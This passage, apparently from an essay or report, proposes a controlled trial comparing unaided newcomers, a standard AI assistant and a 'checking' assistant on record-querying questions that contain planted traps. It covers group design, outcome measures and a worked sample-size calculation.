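But the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Rejecting a right answer about the register might waste an hour, while accepting a wrong one could get an innocent family named in the newspaper. At an error rate of 12%, the paragraphs become the better choice once accepting a wrong answer does about 2.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A list of names for publication would easily meet that condition, but a rough total for a newcomer's own notes might not. In any case, an assistant should express doubt about R and not about the arithmetic, so that people have less reason to reject sound results.

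### A trial with real records

The missing experiment would give newcomers real records with known traps and compare three groups.

| Group | What people use |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The records, the codebook and a simple point-and-click query tool |
| Standard assistant | The same materials and a current assistant |
| Checking assistant | The same materials and the same model, with the seven behaviours |

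Everyone in the trial needs access to the codebook. If only the checking assistant had it, the trial would test the effect of the codebook rather than the behaviours. Everyone should also be able to write to someone who knows the records and replies within minutes. The query tool matters because without it, technical novices working alone would fail at the arithmetic before they had to work out what a code means.

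Participants should be new to the agency, and half of them should be able to read code. Before the trial, staff who maintain the records would determine the right answers and confirm each trap, such as a reversal, a placeholder code or an outdated status field. Each participant would answer eight questions that involve a trap and eight that need only arithmetic. The arithmetic questions would show whether a group had learned to distrust everything, which could otherwise be mistaken for success.

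The main outcomes would be accuracy, confidence and checks performed.

- For accuracy, researchers would score the trap questions and the arithmetic questions separately.
- For confidence, they would ask how sure people are of each final answer, for example the number of households, and not how far they trust the assistant.
- For checks, they would record the screen and count codebook entries opened, separating queries run and messages sent to staff. They should note whether the person or the assistant did each check, because a user who checks less after the assistant has found the right entry may be behaving sensibly.

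People should be allowed to answer "I don't know". The film experiments suggested that people are less willing to do so when asked how confident they are, so half of each group could answer without giving confidence ratings. Researchers should also record how long each answer takes, so that readers can weigh any gain in accuracy against the extra time.

The trial need not be very large. Suppose people with the standard assistant avoid 30% of the traps and people with the checking assistant avoid 45%. With one trap per person, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold requires:

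n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 160 people per group

Giving each person several traps reduces the number of participants needed, though not proportionally, because someone who catches one trap is more likely to catch the next. If the correlation between a person's results on different traps is 0.3, six traps provide as much information as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 2.4 independent ones. About 67 people per group would then be enough, or roughly 200 in all. Participants should learn the right answers only at the end, since an early correction would make them all more wary.

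A good result would be higher accuracy on the trap questions, lower confidence in wrong answers, and little change on the arithmetic questions. If confidence fell equally on both kinds of question, the checking assistant would only have made people less confident in general. A fourth group could use the standard assistant with a line from the codebook added under each answer. If that group did just as well, the other behaviours would hardly justify the time they take and the annoyance they cause.

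Each person would meet eight traps, but the calculation uses only six because the checking assistant should deliberately miss the other two. On those two questions, it would rank the wrong assumptions, run a query that can't distinguish between them, and present its answer as carefully as usual. If its users miss those two traps more often than people with the standard assistant do, its checks have made them complacent, and developers would have to weigh that harm against the gains on the other six.
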